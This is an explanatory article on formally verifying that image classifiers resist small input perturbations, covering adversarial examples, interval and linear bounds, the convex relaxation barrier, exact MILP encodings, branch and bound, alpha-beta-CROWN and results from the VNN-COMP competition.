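# Verifying Neural Network Robustness to Small Perturbations: What the Checks Prove and Why They Do Not Make Models Robust

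## What does a robustness check ask of a neural network?

Robustness verification tries to prove that small changes to the input of a neural network cannot change its output. The network is usually an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed number of classes, such as the ten digits. Since 2013 researchers have known that a change too faint for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier return the wrong class. Testing cannot rule this out, because one picture has far more slightly altered versions than anyone could try. A verifier, the program that carries out the check, analyzes all of them together. Interest is greatest where a wrong output could do harm, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) gives driving, aircraft collision avoidance, nuclear reactor monitoring and medical devices as examples.

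### The classifier and its margin

A classifier is a function f that takes a list of numbers x, the input vector, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. For an image, x holds the brightness of every pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The network computes the scores through several layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. This function is commonly the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and constants, and they stay fixed during the robustness check that follows.

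Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, four ReLU units in two layers, and two class scores y₁ and y₂:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For the input (1, 0), the first layer outputs 1 and 1, the second outputs 4 and 1, and the scores are 4 and −9, so the network predicts class 1. Suppose class 1 is correct. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, which here is 4 − (−9) = 13. It is positive when the network classifies the input correctly and negative when it misclassifies it, so it also shows how far the scores would have to move before the prediction changed.

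### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a network can do well on new pictures and still misclassify nearly identical copies of them. For a given image x, they searched for the smallest change r that would make the network assign x + r to a chosen wrong class, with every pixel still in the valid range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method. In every network they studied, the search produced a misclassified near-copy of every image they tried. For AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, the average change was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary digital image. They called these near-copies adversarial examples. The term now means a slightly perturbed input that the network misclassifies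 although its true class has not changed. A perturbation is any change to an input, usually of limited size.

Random noise does far less damage than changes tailored to the network. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced one small network's accuracy to 0% with tailored changes averaging 0.058 per pixel. Random noise nearly twice as large caused that network no errors. Even when they added noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, about half the classifications stayed correct. Harmful directions are therefore rare, and a tester who samples perturbations at random will almost always miss them.

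*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) explains part of this phenomenon. It studies convolutional networks, long the standard type for images, with random weights and a single output whose sign decides between two classes. With high probability, the output is at most some constant a in size, while its gradient (its rate of steepest change) has length at least some constant C and hardly varies near the input. Moving the input a distance of 2a/C along the gradient, in the direction that pushes the output towards zero, therefore changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to flip its sign and change the class. For typical inputs, this distance is of the order of ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and d is the number of its entries, so the relative change needed shrinks as images grow. The theorem covers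 only untrained networks with smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It therefore does not directly explain why trained classifiers fail, but it does show that this kind of fragility can exist before training.

### What counts as a small perturbation

A proof needs an exact meaning for "small", so researchers choose a distance measure and a radius ε, the largest perturbation the check allows. The norm ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. Most papers use one of two distances. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single number in the vector. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

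A common choice is the ℓ∞ distance with ε = 8/255. Digital images store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so 8/255 is eight steps, or about 3% of the range. A pixel at level 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and every other pixel can independently change by up to eight steps at the same time. A pixel at level 3 can only range from 0 to 11, because checks normally allow only valid images. Each image in CIFAR-10, a common dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Each number can take up to 17 values, so the ball around one photograph contains as many as 10³⁷⁸⁰ different images.

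The ℓ2 ball has a different shape. With a radius of 0.5, it lets an attacker change one number by half the brightness range and leave the rest alone, or change all 3,072 numbers by just over two steps each. The corners of the ℓ∞ ball at 8/255 lie outside it, at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74 from the centre. Neither ball contains the other, so a proof for one does not settle the question for the other.

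### Local robustness as a minimum

With these pieces the question can take its exact form. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, define local robustness at an input x with correct class y as follows:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, the highest score in f(x′) is that of class y.

They then restate it in terms of the margin. The network is locally robust at x exactly when

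min over all x′ in the ball of [ f_y(x′) − max_{i≠y} f_i(x′) ] > 0.

A question about an enormous set of inputs has become a question about the sign of one number, the worst margin in the ball.

For the small network above, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around (1, 0) is the square where x₁ runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5. Everywhere in this square, the two sums in the first layer are zero or positive, and the margin is 12x₁ − 6x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂). The margin falls as x₁ decreases and as x₂ increases, so it drops from 13 at the centre to a minimum of 3 at the corner (0.5, 0.5). Because the minimum is positive, the network is locally robust at (1, 0) for radius 0.5. At radius 1, the ball reaches (0, 0), where both scores are zero and neither class wins. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call this limiting distance the maximal safe radius.

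With four ReLU units, the exact minimum margin can be found by hand. In general, finding it is NP-hard, and the known exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. For networks with thousands of units, verifiers therefore often compute a guaranteed lower bound on the margin over the whole ball instead. If that bound is positive, the property holds.

Definitions of robustness differ in what they compare the perturbed prediction with. Le and Cao use the network's own prediction at x, while others use the correct class. The two definitions are equivalent for images that the network classifies correctly. Le and Cao's definition can also hold for a misclassified image, because it requires only that the prediction stay the same.

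### Proved, refuted or undecided

In practice, each check has a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) defines one instance in the annual competition for these tools as a network, a property and a time limit. The property might be local robustness at one digit image for a given ε. Le and Cao ran such checks on the first 100 test images of each dataset, at several radii, with a limit of five minutes per check.

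A verifier can return three verdicts, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1, −1 and 0. A 1 means the verifier has proved local robustness, a −1 means it has found a counterexample (an input inside the ball that receives a different class), and a 0 means it has reached no conclusion. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it and checking the class. When two tools disagree, the competition's organisers therefore accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies an input that passes this test. A proof of robustness is harder to confirm because it covers every input in the ball.

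A verifier can return "undecided" for two reasons. Some verifiers approximate the network's possible outputs with a larger, simpler set, which may include a misclassification that the network never produces. Others would eventually reach an answer but run out of time. Researchers call a verifier sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a yes or no given enough time. Even a complete verifier can therefore leave cases undecided under a time limit. In the experiments of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which allowed 45 seconds per query, between 1% and 5% of queries timed out, depending on the dataset, so the robustness of those inputs remained unknown.

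### Why a failed attack is not a proof

Most published robustness figures come from attacks, which take much less computation than proofs. An attack is a search for a counterexample. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the ball, moves repeatedly in the direction that most increases the network's error, and returns to the ball whenever a step leads outside. If PGD finds a misclassified input, the network is not robust within that ball. If it finds none, this shows only that this search, with these settings, did not find one.

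Once verifiers could give a definite answer for every image in a test set, researchers could measure how often an attack misses a counterexample. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) did this for several MNIST classifiers. For one of them, at ε = 0.4, PGD found a misclassification within the ball for 39.22% of test images. The exact share was 48.98%, so PGD missed almost one test image in ten.

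An attack can miss more counterexamples when a defence obstructs its search. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients that an attack follows but does not remove the counterexamples. Researchers built AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, to measure robustness more reliably. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when AutoAttack's designers retested more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy was lower in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

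AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that gives every class a second, "dummy" output and counts it as the same class. When AutoAttack lowers the true class's score, the model chooses that class's dummy output instead, so its final prediction is still correct. An attack aimed at both outputs cut the measured robustness on CIFAR-10 from 58.61% to 29.52% at ε = 8/255. Large recent models that answer questions about images had also seemed to withstand attempts to make them report a different picture at ε of 4/255 or less, until *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) tested a new attack. At 4/255, the attack made Qwen3-VL name a chosen false object, confirm its presence and deny the real one in 38% of cases.

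### Three kinds of accuracy

Verdicts on single images add up to a figure for a whole test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that also survive the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust at the given radius. Suppose that a test set of 1,000 images divides like this:

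| Outcome at a fixed ε | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without any perturbation | 200 |
| Classified correctly, but an attack finds a counterexample | 300 |
| Classified correctly and proved robust | 450 |
| Classified correctly, no counterexample and no proof | 50 |

Clean accuracy is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The network still classifies 500 images correctly after the attack, so empirical robust accuracy is 50%. Certified accuracy is 45%. The true robust accuracy, the share of images for which no counterexample exists, is between 45% and 50%, depending on the 50 undecided images. Neither the attack nor the verifier changes the network's weights. If a faster verifier later proved the last 50 images robust, certified accuracy would rise to 50%, but the network would be the same.

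Researchers can test their tools by comparing the two robust figures, because a certified accuracy above the empirical one at the same radius would mean there is an error somewhere. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) runs AutoAttack partly to check its certificates in this way. The two bounds can meet when no image remains undecided. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none, so its robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%.

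Usually a gap remains between empirical and certified robust accuracy, and its size varies widely. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) compare networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. One, which they trained on attacked images, has a clean accuracy of 78.71% and an empirical robust accuracy of 35.93%. Its certified accuracy is about zero, since the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. Another, which they trained to make proofs easier, has a clean accuracy of 54.28%, an empirical robust accuracy of 36.02% and a certified accuracy of 35.41%. The two networks are about equally robust to the attacks tested. However, the second network's true robust accuracy is known to within 0.61 percentage points, while the first's could be almost anything up to 35.93%.

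## How does a verifier prove that no small perturbation changes the output?

A verifier often fails to prove robustness at an input where the network is in fact robust, because the lower bound it computes for the margin is too low. Fast methods give loose bounds, exact methods are slow, and current tools combine the two. A toy network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how each method works. Its margin is

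m = 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The margin at the input (0, 0) is 0.5, so the network classifies this input correctly. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2 around it is the square where x₁ and x₂ each range from −0.2 to 0.2. Let z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ be the inputs to the two ReLUs, and a₁ and a₂ their outputs.

The true minimum is easy to find by hand for a network this small. The margin is 0.5 − 2x₁ where z₁ and z₂ are both positive, 0.5 − x₁ − |x₂| where only one of them is positive, and 0.5 where neither is. None of these expressions falls below 0.1 in the square, so the network is robust at radius 0.2.

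### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. In the square, z₁ and z₂ both lie between −0.4 and 0.4, so a₁ and a₂ both lie between 0 and 0.4. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.3. This bound is negative, so the verdict is "undecided".

The general rule is short. Suppose a layer computes z = Wa + b, and each entry of a lies within a distance r of a central value c (both r and c are vectors, with one entry per neuron). Then z lies within

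Wc + b ± |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with all minus signs removed. The ReLU turns the limits l and u of each entry into max(0, l) and max(0, u), which become the limits for the next layer. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

IBP gives a loose bound because it treats the neurons as independent. In the toy network, a₁ reaches 0.4 only at the corner (0.2, 0.2) and a₂ only at (0.2, −0.2), so no single input brings both to 0.4. In a deep network, this looseness can build up from layer to layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that the bound can be quite weak for general networks, but they trained networks for which it is tight.

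### Linear bounds

A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. It encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. If z has limits l < 0 < u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two end points of the ReLU's graph. It forms a triangle with the graph, so researchers call this the triangle relaxation. A relaxation is a simpler set that contains every output the network can produce. A ReLU is called stable if its input limits are both positive or both negative. It then behaves like a straight line over the whole ball and needs no approximation. All other ReLUs are called unstable.

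In the toy network, the upper line is a ≤ 0.5z + 0.2 for both ReLUs. Substituting it into the margin gives

m ≥ 0.5 − (0.5z₁ + 0.2) − (0.5z₂ + 0.2) = 0.1 − x₁.

The two x₂ terms cancel, and IBP does not capture this cancellation. The lowest value in the square is −0.1, at x₁ = 0.2. This is tighter than −0.3, but the result is still "undecided".

For deeper networks the calculation runs backwards from the output. It starts with the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each ReLU with its upper line where the weight is negative and with its lower line where the weight is positive. Then it writes the result in terms of the layer before, and repeats these steps until only the input is left. The result has the form m ≥ A·x + c. Over an ℓ∞ ball with centre x̂, the minimum of the right-hand side is

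A·x̂ + c − ε‖A‖₁,

where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of A's entries. For an ℓ2 ball, the ordinary length of A takes its place. The lines need limits l and u for every hidden neuron, so the verifier first runs the same backward calculation for the neurons of each layer in turn.

### The convex relaxation barrier

No other convex shape around each ReLU would make this proof succeed. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and efficient algorithms exist for minimising a linear function over such sets. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains a ReLU's graph between its limits. So −0.1 is the best bound for the toy network that any convex method can reach from these limits if it relaxes each ReLU separately.

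In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues measured how much this limit matters in practice. They showed that the verifiers of the time based on linear programming all fit one framework, which relaxes each layer's activation functions separately. They then computed the best bound possible within that framework by solving an optimisation problem for every neuron. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

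The optimal relaxation was only modestly better than the quick methods. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on attacked images, a quick method could not rule out a misclassification at ε = 0.1 for 71.34% of the test images. The optimal relaxation lowered this to 61.59%. PGD, the standard attack, found a misclassification for only 15.86%, and an exact solver with an hour per image placed the true share between 16.25% and 34.37%. So for at least 27% of the test images, the network was robust but the optimal relaxation could not prove it.

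The size of the gap depends on how the network was trained. When Salman and colleagues trained a network of the same design with a linear relaxation, the optimal relaxation left 17.24% of images unproved at ε = 0.1, close to the exact figure of 14.45%. The barrier limits what a verifier can prove about ordinary networks, but it matters much less for networks trained with a linear relaxation.

Relaxing several ReLUs together avoids the barrier. In the toy network, the triangles allow a₁ + a₂ to be as large as x₁ + 0.4, but over the square the sum never exceeds x₁ + 0.2. Adding this one inequality raises the lower bound on the margin to 0.3 − x₁, which is at least 0.1, so the proof succeeds. Large networks contain a vast number of groups of neurons, so the difficulty is finding useful joint inequalities with little computation.

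### Exact encodings and NP-completeness

A verifier can also get past the barrier by keeping every ReLU exact. Each ReLU is either on (output z) or off (output 0), and it is linear in both states. Once the verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which linear programming solves efficiently. But the number of combinations of states doubles with each added ReLU, so 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

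*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) treats verification as a satisfiability problem, which means determining whether any values of the variables meet a list of constraints. For the toy network, the constraints require that x₁ and x₂ lie in the square, a₁ = ReLU(z₁), a₂ = ReLU(z₂), and 0.5 − a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0. No values meet all of these, so no counterexample exists. Earlier solvers could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It starts from values that may violate some constraints, including the ReLU equations, and corrects them step by step. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only occasionally, when these corrections neither find a solution nor rule one out.

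Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. They also proved local robustness at certain inputs.

The same paper proved that this kind of verification is NP-complete. For NP-complete problems, a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Checking is quick here because a list of on and off states reduces the problem to one linear program. Finding a counterexample is hard because ReLUs can compute logical operations. If p, q and r are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r) computes a logical "or", which is 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. For p between 0 and 1, the expression p − ReLU(2p − 1) is zero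 only if p is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero excludes fractions. A network can therefore encode a long logical formula, and a verifier that was always fast could quickly determine whether the formula can be true, which is a well-known NP-complete problem.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many actual checks are much easier. Tjeng and colleagues showed this with a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each unstable ReLU with limits l and u, they add a variable δ that is 0 or 1, and four constraints:

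a ≥ z, a ≥ 0, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

These constraints force a = z when δ = 1 and a = 0 when δ = 0. If δ can take any value from 0 to 1, they describe exactly the triangle from the linear method. The two approaches therefore differ only in whether δ must be a whole number, and that requirement makes the problem hard.

Stable ReLUs need no δ, and a large share of the ReLUs in Tjeng and colleagues' networks were stable over the small balls they checked, so they could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. Their verifier first finds limits with interval arithmetic, then computes tighter limits, which take longer, only where they could help. On one MNIST network trained for robustness, at ε = 0.1, it took an average of 3.52 seconds per image, nearly all for finding limits. When they computed the limits for all possible images instead of for the ball alone, the average rose to 57.96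 seconds. The verifier was roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest perturbation that changes the class.

Exact methods long used one on/off variable for each unstable ReLU. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, proved that some of these variables are unnecessary. When the solver minimises an expression containing +ReLU(z), it makes a as small as the constraints a ≥ z and a ≥ 0 allow, which is already the correct value, so δ is not needed. With −ReLU(z), as in the toy network, the solver makes a as large as possible, so δ is needed to keep it at the correct value. This removes half of the variables in the last hidden layer, averaged over lower and upper bounds. Unless P = NP, no such saving is possible in earlier layers. Xu and colleagues work around this by treating each layer in turn as the last one and computing tight limits for it, which makes many later ReLUs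 stable. Their verifier took up to 66.7% less time than β-CROWN, a leading method explained in the next sections.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines bounds that are quick to compute with case splitting. The verifier first computes a lower bound for the whole ball. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished. If not, the verifier splits the problem in two, usually by fixing an unstable ReLU as on in one part and off in the other, and computes a new bound for each part. A fixed ReLU is linear, so it no longer adds approximation error.

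For the toy network at ε = 0.2, the linear bound on the whole square was −0.1. Splitting on the sign of z₁ gives two halves:

- Where z₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the margin is 0.5 − a₂. Since a₂ is at most 0.4, the margin is at least 0.1, which proves this half at once.
- Where z₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs x₁ + x₂. The upper line for the second ReLU gives m ≥ 0.3 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which falls to −0.1 at the corner (0.2, 0.2). This half needs another split.

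The verifier then splits the second half on the sign of z₂, which removes the last approximation. The margin is exactly 0.5 − x₁ − x₂ where z₂ ≤ 0 and 0.5 − 2x₁ where z₂ ≥ 0. Both are at least 0.1 in the square. The margin is now proved positive on all three pieces, which together cover the square, so the network is robust at radius 0.2.

The same calculations give a largest radius for each method:

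| Method | Lower bound on the margin | At ε = 0.2 | Certifies every radius below |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.5 − 4ε | −0.3 (undecided) | 0.125 |
| Linear bounds | 0.5 − 3ε | −0.1 (undecided) | about 0.167 |
| Branch and bound (exact minimum) | 0.5 − 2ε | 0.1 (robust) | 0.25 |

At ε = 0.3 no proof can exist because the ball contains a counterexample. At the input (0.3, 0), both ReLUs output 0.3 and the margin is −0.1. At ε = 0.2 the network is robust, and the three methods reach different verdicts only because their bounds differ.

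Branch and bound keeps a list of unproved parts. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as a loop. The verifier takes a part from the list and bounds its margin. If the bound is positive, it discards the part; otherwise, it splits the part and puts both halves back on the list. The property holds if the list becomes empty. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* describes a version that also searches for a counterexample before each bounding step and stops if it finds one. The loop must end because a network has finitely many ReLUs and becomes linear on a part where all of them are fixed. Branch and bound is therefore complete, provided that it computes the bounds exactly on those parts.

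The number of parts can still double with each level of splitting. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how verifiers tighten the limits again after every split so they can discard parts early and keep the search tree small.

A verifier can also cut the ball into smaller boxes. For the toy network, one cut at x₁ = 0.1 is enough, because the linear lower bound is then positive on both sides, about 0.07 on the left and 0.02 on the right. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that as the boxes shrink, the linear approximation becomes accurate enough to prove the property. A graphics processor (GPU) can bound many boxes at the same time. Cutting the input suits networks with few inputs, such as aircraft or robot controllers. Splitting ReLUs usually works better for images, which have thousands of inputs.

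### How α,β-CROWN works

The best-known tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition again in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a description of its parts by the tool's developers. CROWN is the backward linear-bound calculation, and α and β are two sets of numbers that the tool adjusts to raise the lower bound.

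The α values are the slopes of the lower lines, αz ≤ ReLU(z). Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, but some give a much tighter one. For example, take a different margin, 0.1 + ReLU(z) − 0.5z, with z between −0.4 and 0.4. Replacing ReLU(z) with αz gives 0.1 + (α − 0.5)z. Its minimum is −0.1 with α = 0 or α = 1, and 0.1 with α = 0.5, which is the margin's true minimum. The tool searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing them in the direction that raises the bound. If the search stops early, the bound is looser but still valid. Optimising the slopes does not help with the first toy network, because both of its ReLUs enter with a minus sign and so use only the upper line.

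The β values let the linear bound account for splits. Suppose that in the half where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, a verifier has the lower bound 0.2 − x₁ − x₂. Its minimum over the whole square of radius 0.2 is −0.2, at the corner (0.2, 0.2), which lies outside this half. Within the half, β(x₁ + x₂) is zero or negative for every β ≥ 0, so adding it keeps the lower bound valid. With β = 1, the bound becomes 0.2 everywhere. Each split adds one β, and the tool adjusts all of them along with the slopes by gradient ascent.

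Earlier verifiers accounted for splits with linear-programming solvers, which were slow. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) introduced the β values and reported that branch and bound ran up to three orders of magnitude faster than with such solvers. Its calculation consists mainly of matrix multiplications, so a GPU can run it for many parts of the problem at once.

A typical check runs in stages. In the experiments in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), α,β-CROWN first ran an attack, since a counterexample would end the check immediately. If the attack failed, the tool computed linear bounds for the whole ball. It started branch and bound only if those bounds were inconclusive. The tool can also add cutting planes, which are inequalities that link several neurons and hold for the exact network but not for its relaxation. The inequality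 a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + 0.2 is a cutting plane for the toy network. For smaller networks, the tool can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, along with the tight limits already found.

### Clipping away what is already proved

A bound that fails on the whole ball may still succeed on part of it. The linear bound for the toy network was m ≥ 0.1 − x₁, which is positive wherever x₁ < 0.1, so only the strip from x₁ = 0.1 to x₁ = 0.2 remains to be checked. There, z₁ and z₂ range from −0.1 to 0.4 instead of from −0.4 to 0.4. With these limits, the linear method gives m ≥ 0.02, which completes the proof without a split.

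Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, built this idea into α,β-CROWN. Earlier versions computed the limits for hidden neurons only once, at the start, because recomputing them after each split was too slow. Clip-and-Verify shrinks the input box using linear inequalities that arise during the search, from splits or from partly successful bounds. It then updates the limits for the smaller box by re-evaluating stored linear bounds. For a network with three hidden layers, a full recomputation could take 10 seconds per part, while the update took 0.3 seconds. A slower variant, complete clipping, uses the inequalities to tighten the limits of individual neurons directly.

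Complete clipping reduced the number of parts most on a benchmark of neural-network controllers, from 142 million to 5.3 million (96%). The time fell by much less, from 115 to 84 seconds, because each part took more work. On another benchmark, complete clipping halved the number of parts but raised the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, so the number of parts alone is a poor measure of speed. The variant that needs less computation took 1,166 seconds on that benchmark.

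For image classifiers, the useful measure of clipping is how many more checks succeed. Zhou and colleagues' comparison included a benchmark of 200 checks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The strongest earlier version of the tool proved 121 of them, and clipping raised this to 131. Attacks had found counterexamples for 32 of the others, leaving 37 with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

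### Choosing the next split

The order of the splits can determine whether a check finishes in time. The order makes no difference in the toy network because its two ReLUs are mirror images. In a large network, however, splitting a ReLU that barely affects the margin doubles the number of parts and gains almost nothing. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the problem as choosing the neuron whose split most reduces the total relaxation error.

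Finding the best ReLU to split takes too much computation, so verifiers use rules of thumb. One common rule, BaBSR, scores each unstable ReLU by quickly estimating how much splitting it would improve the bound. Another, filtered smart branching (FSB), takes the ReLUs with the best scores, tries splitting each, and keeps the split that improves the bound most. FSB looks one split ahead, and Davis and colleagues tested whether looking two ahead is worth the extra time. They looked two ahead only in the first few rounds of splitting, because every part created later inherits those choices.

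In α,β-CROWN, the longer lookahead cut the average time on proofs that needed branch and bound by 15% to 24%, depending on the network, and allowed two more instances to be solved. The gains were larger but less consistent in Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, where the number of solved instances rose from 30 to 47 out of 235 on one benchmark but fell slightly on some MNIST networks. Lookahead helps mainly on hard problems. It slowed one easy check from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds but cut one hard check from 538 to 66 seconds.

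Ren and colleagues save time by skipping levels of the search tree. Along any path down the tree, each split usually raises the lower bound, until it turns positive and the path can end. Ordinary branch and bound computes a bound after every split. Their tool, BMiner, fixes several ReLUs at once, uses the rate of improvement to estimate where the bound will turn positive, and checks there. The method relies on the bound rising steadily, which α,β-CROWN does not guarantee, since its slopes can change after a split. On four of the five networks they examined, more than 97% of paths had a bound that never fell; on the fifth, 72% did. Over 500 checks, BMiner reduced the average time by 17% to 30%, depending on the network.

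### Tighter relaxations for ℓ2 balls

Most of these techniques were developed for the ℓ∞ ball, which is a box. The usual method gives much looser bounds for an ℓ2 ball, because it encloses the possible values of each layer in a box. The corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 100 times as far for a layer of 10,000 neurons.

SDP-CROWN, a method from 2025, added an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) to the box. It derived its bounds from semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation that can describe round sets and relate many neurons to one another. However, its ellipsoids must line up with the coordinate axes, and a layer's weights usually tilt them, so the tool has to enclose the tilted ellipsoid in a larger one that does line up. This loosens the bounds only a little if the developers trained the network to react weakly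 to changes in its input, but a great deal otherwise.

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, keep the tilted shape. Handling it exactly would require solving a large semidefinite program at every step, so they use a simpler condition that still guarantees a valid bound. They also let the tool choose the slopes of its lines to suit the new shape. On five networks that were not specially trained to avoid strong reactions to perturbations, verified accuracy was 17 to 57.5 percentage points higher than with the best earlier method, and 27 to 63.5 points higher when they added branch and bound.

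One of these networks was a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on attacked images. At an ℓ2 radius of 32/255, SDP-CROWN proved robustness for 9% of the test images and β-CROWN for 12.5%. The new bounds alone proved it for 39.5%, and adding branch and bound raised this to 49%. Attacks showed that at most 63.5% of the images could be robust. The new bounds took about 25 seconds per image, three times as long as SDP-CROWN but a fifth as long as β-CROWN.

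### Running cheap methods first

A valid proof from any one method is enough, so a verifier can try several, starting with the fastest. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, tested this on an MNIST network, with a fast linear method followed by a slow semidefinite one. The slow method alone took 156 minutes and certified 22% of the inputs. The cascade took 72 minutes and certified 36%, against an upper limit of 48%. The slow method should in theory have certified everything that the fast one did, but its solver failed to converge on some inputs, and the fast method supplied the missing proofs.

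## How large a network can be verified, and how far can the verdict be trusted?

The number of parameters (weights and constants) poorly predicts whether a verifier can handle a network. In 2025 the best tool settled every check in a benchmark built on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but left more than a third of the checks undecided on vision transformers with about 70,000. The number of inputs that can change, the size of the changes and the training method matter more. A definite verdict can be wrong because verifiers contain bugs and because most proofs leave out the rounding in computer arithmetic.

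### The verification competition

Most of the evidence on scale comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers that began in 2020. The organisers run every tool themselves, on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Researchers and companies propose the benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits may total at most six hours. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided instance earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. In 2025 the tool CORA solved 11 of 12 instances on a benchmark of safety checks for controllers, got the other one wrong, and scored −40 points.

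The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 points, and the others receive a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools in 2025 on the 16 benchmarks of the regular track, each of which had received votes from at least half of the participants. α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 out of 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples.

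Easy instances account for much of that 95% solve rate. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances in a benchmark of two small text classifiers, each with a single hidden layer of 128 units. Of the 124 instances it did not solve, 96 came from two benchmarks of image classifiers with millions of parameters.

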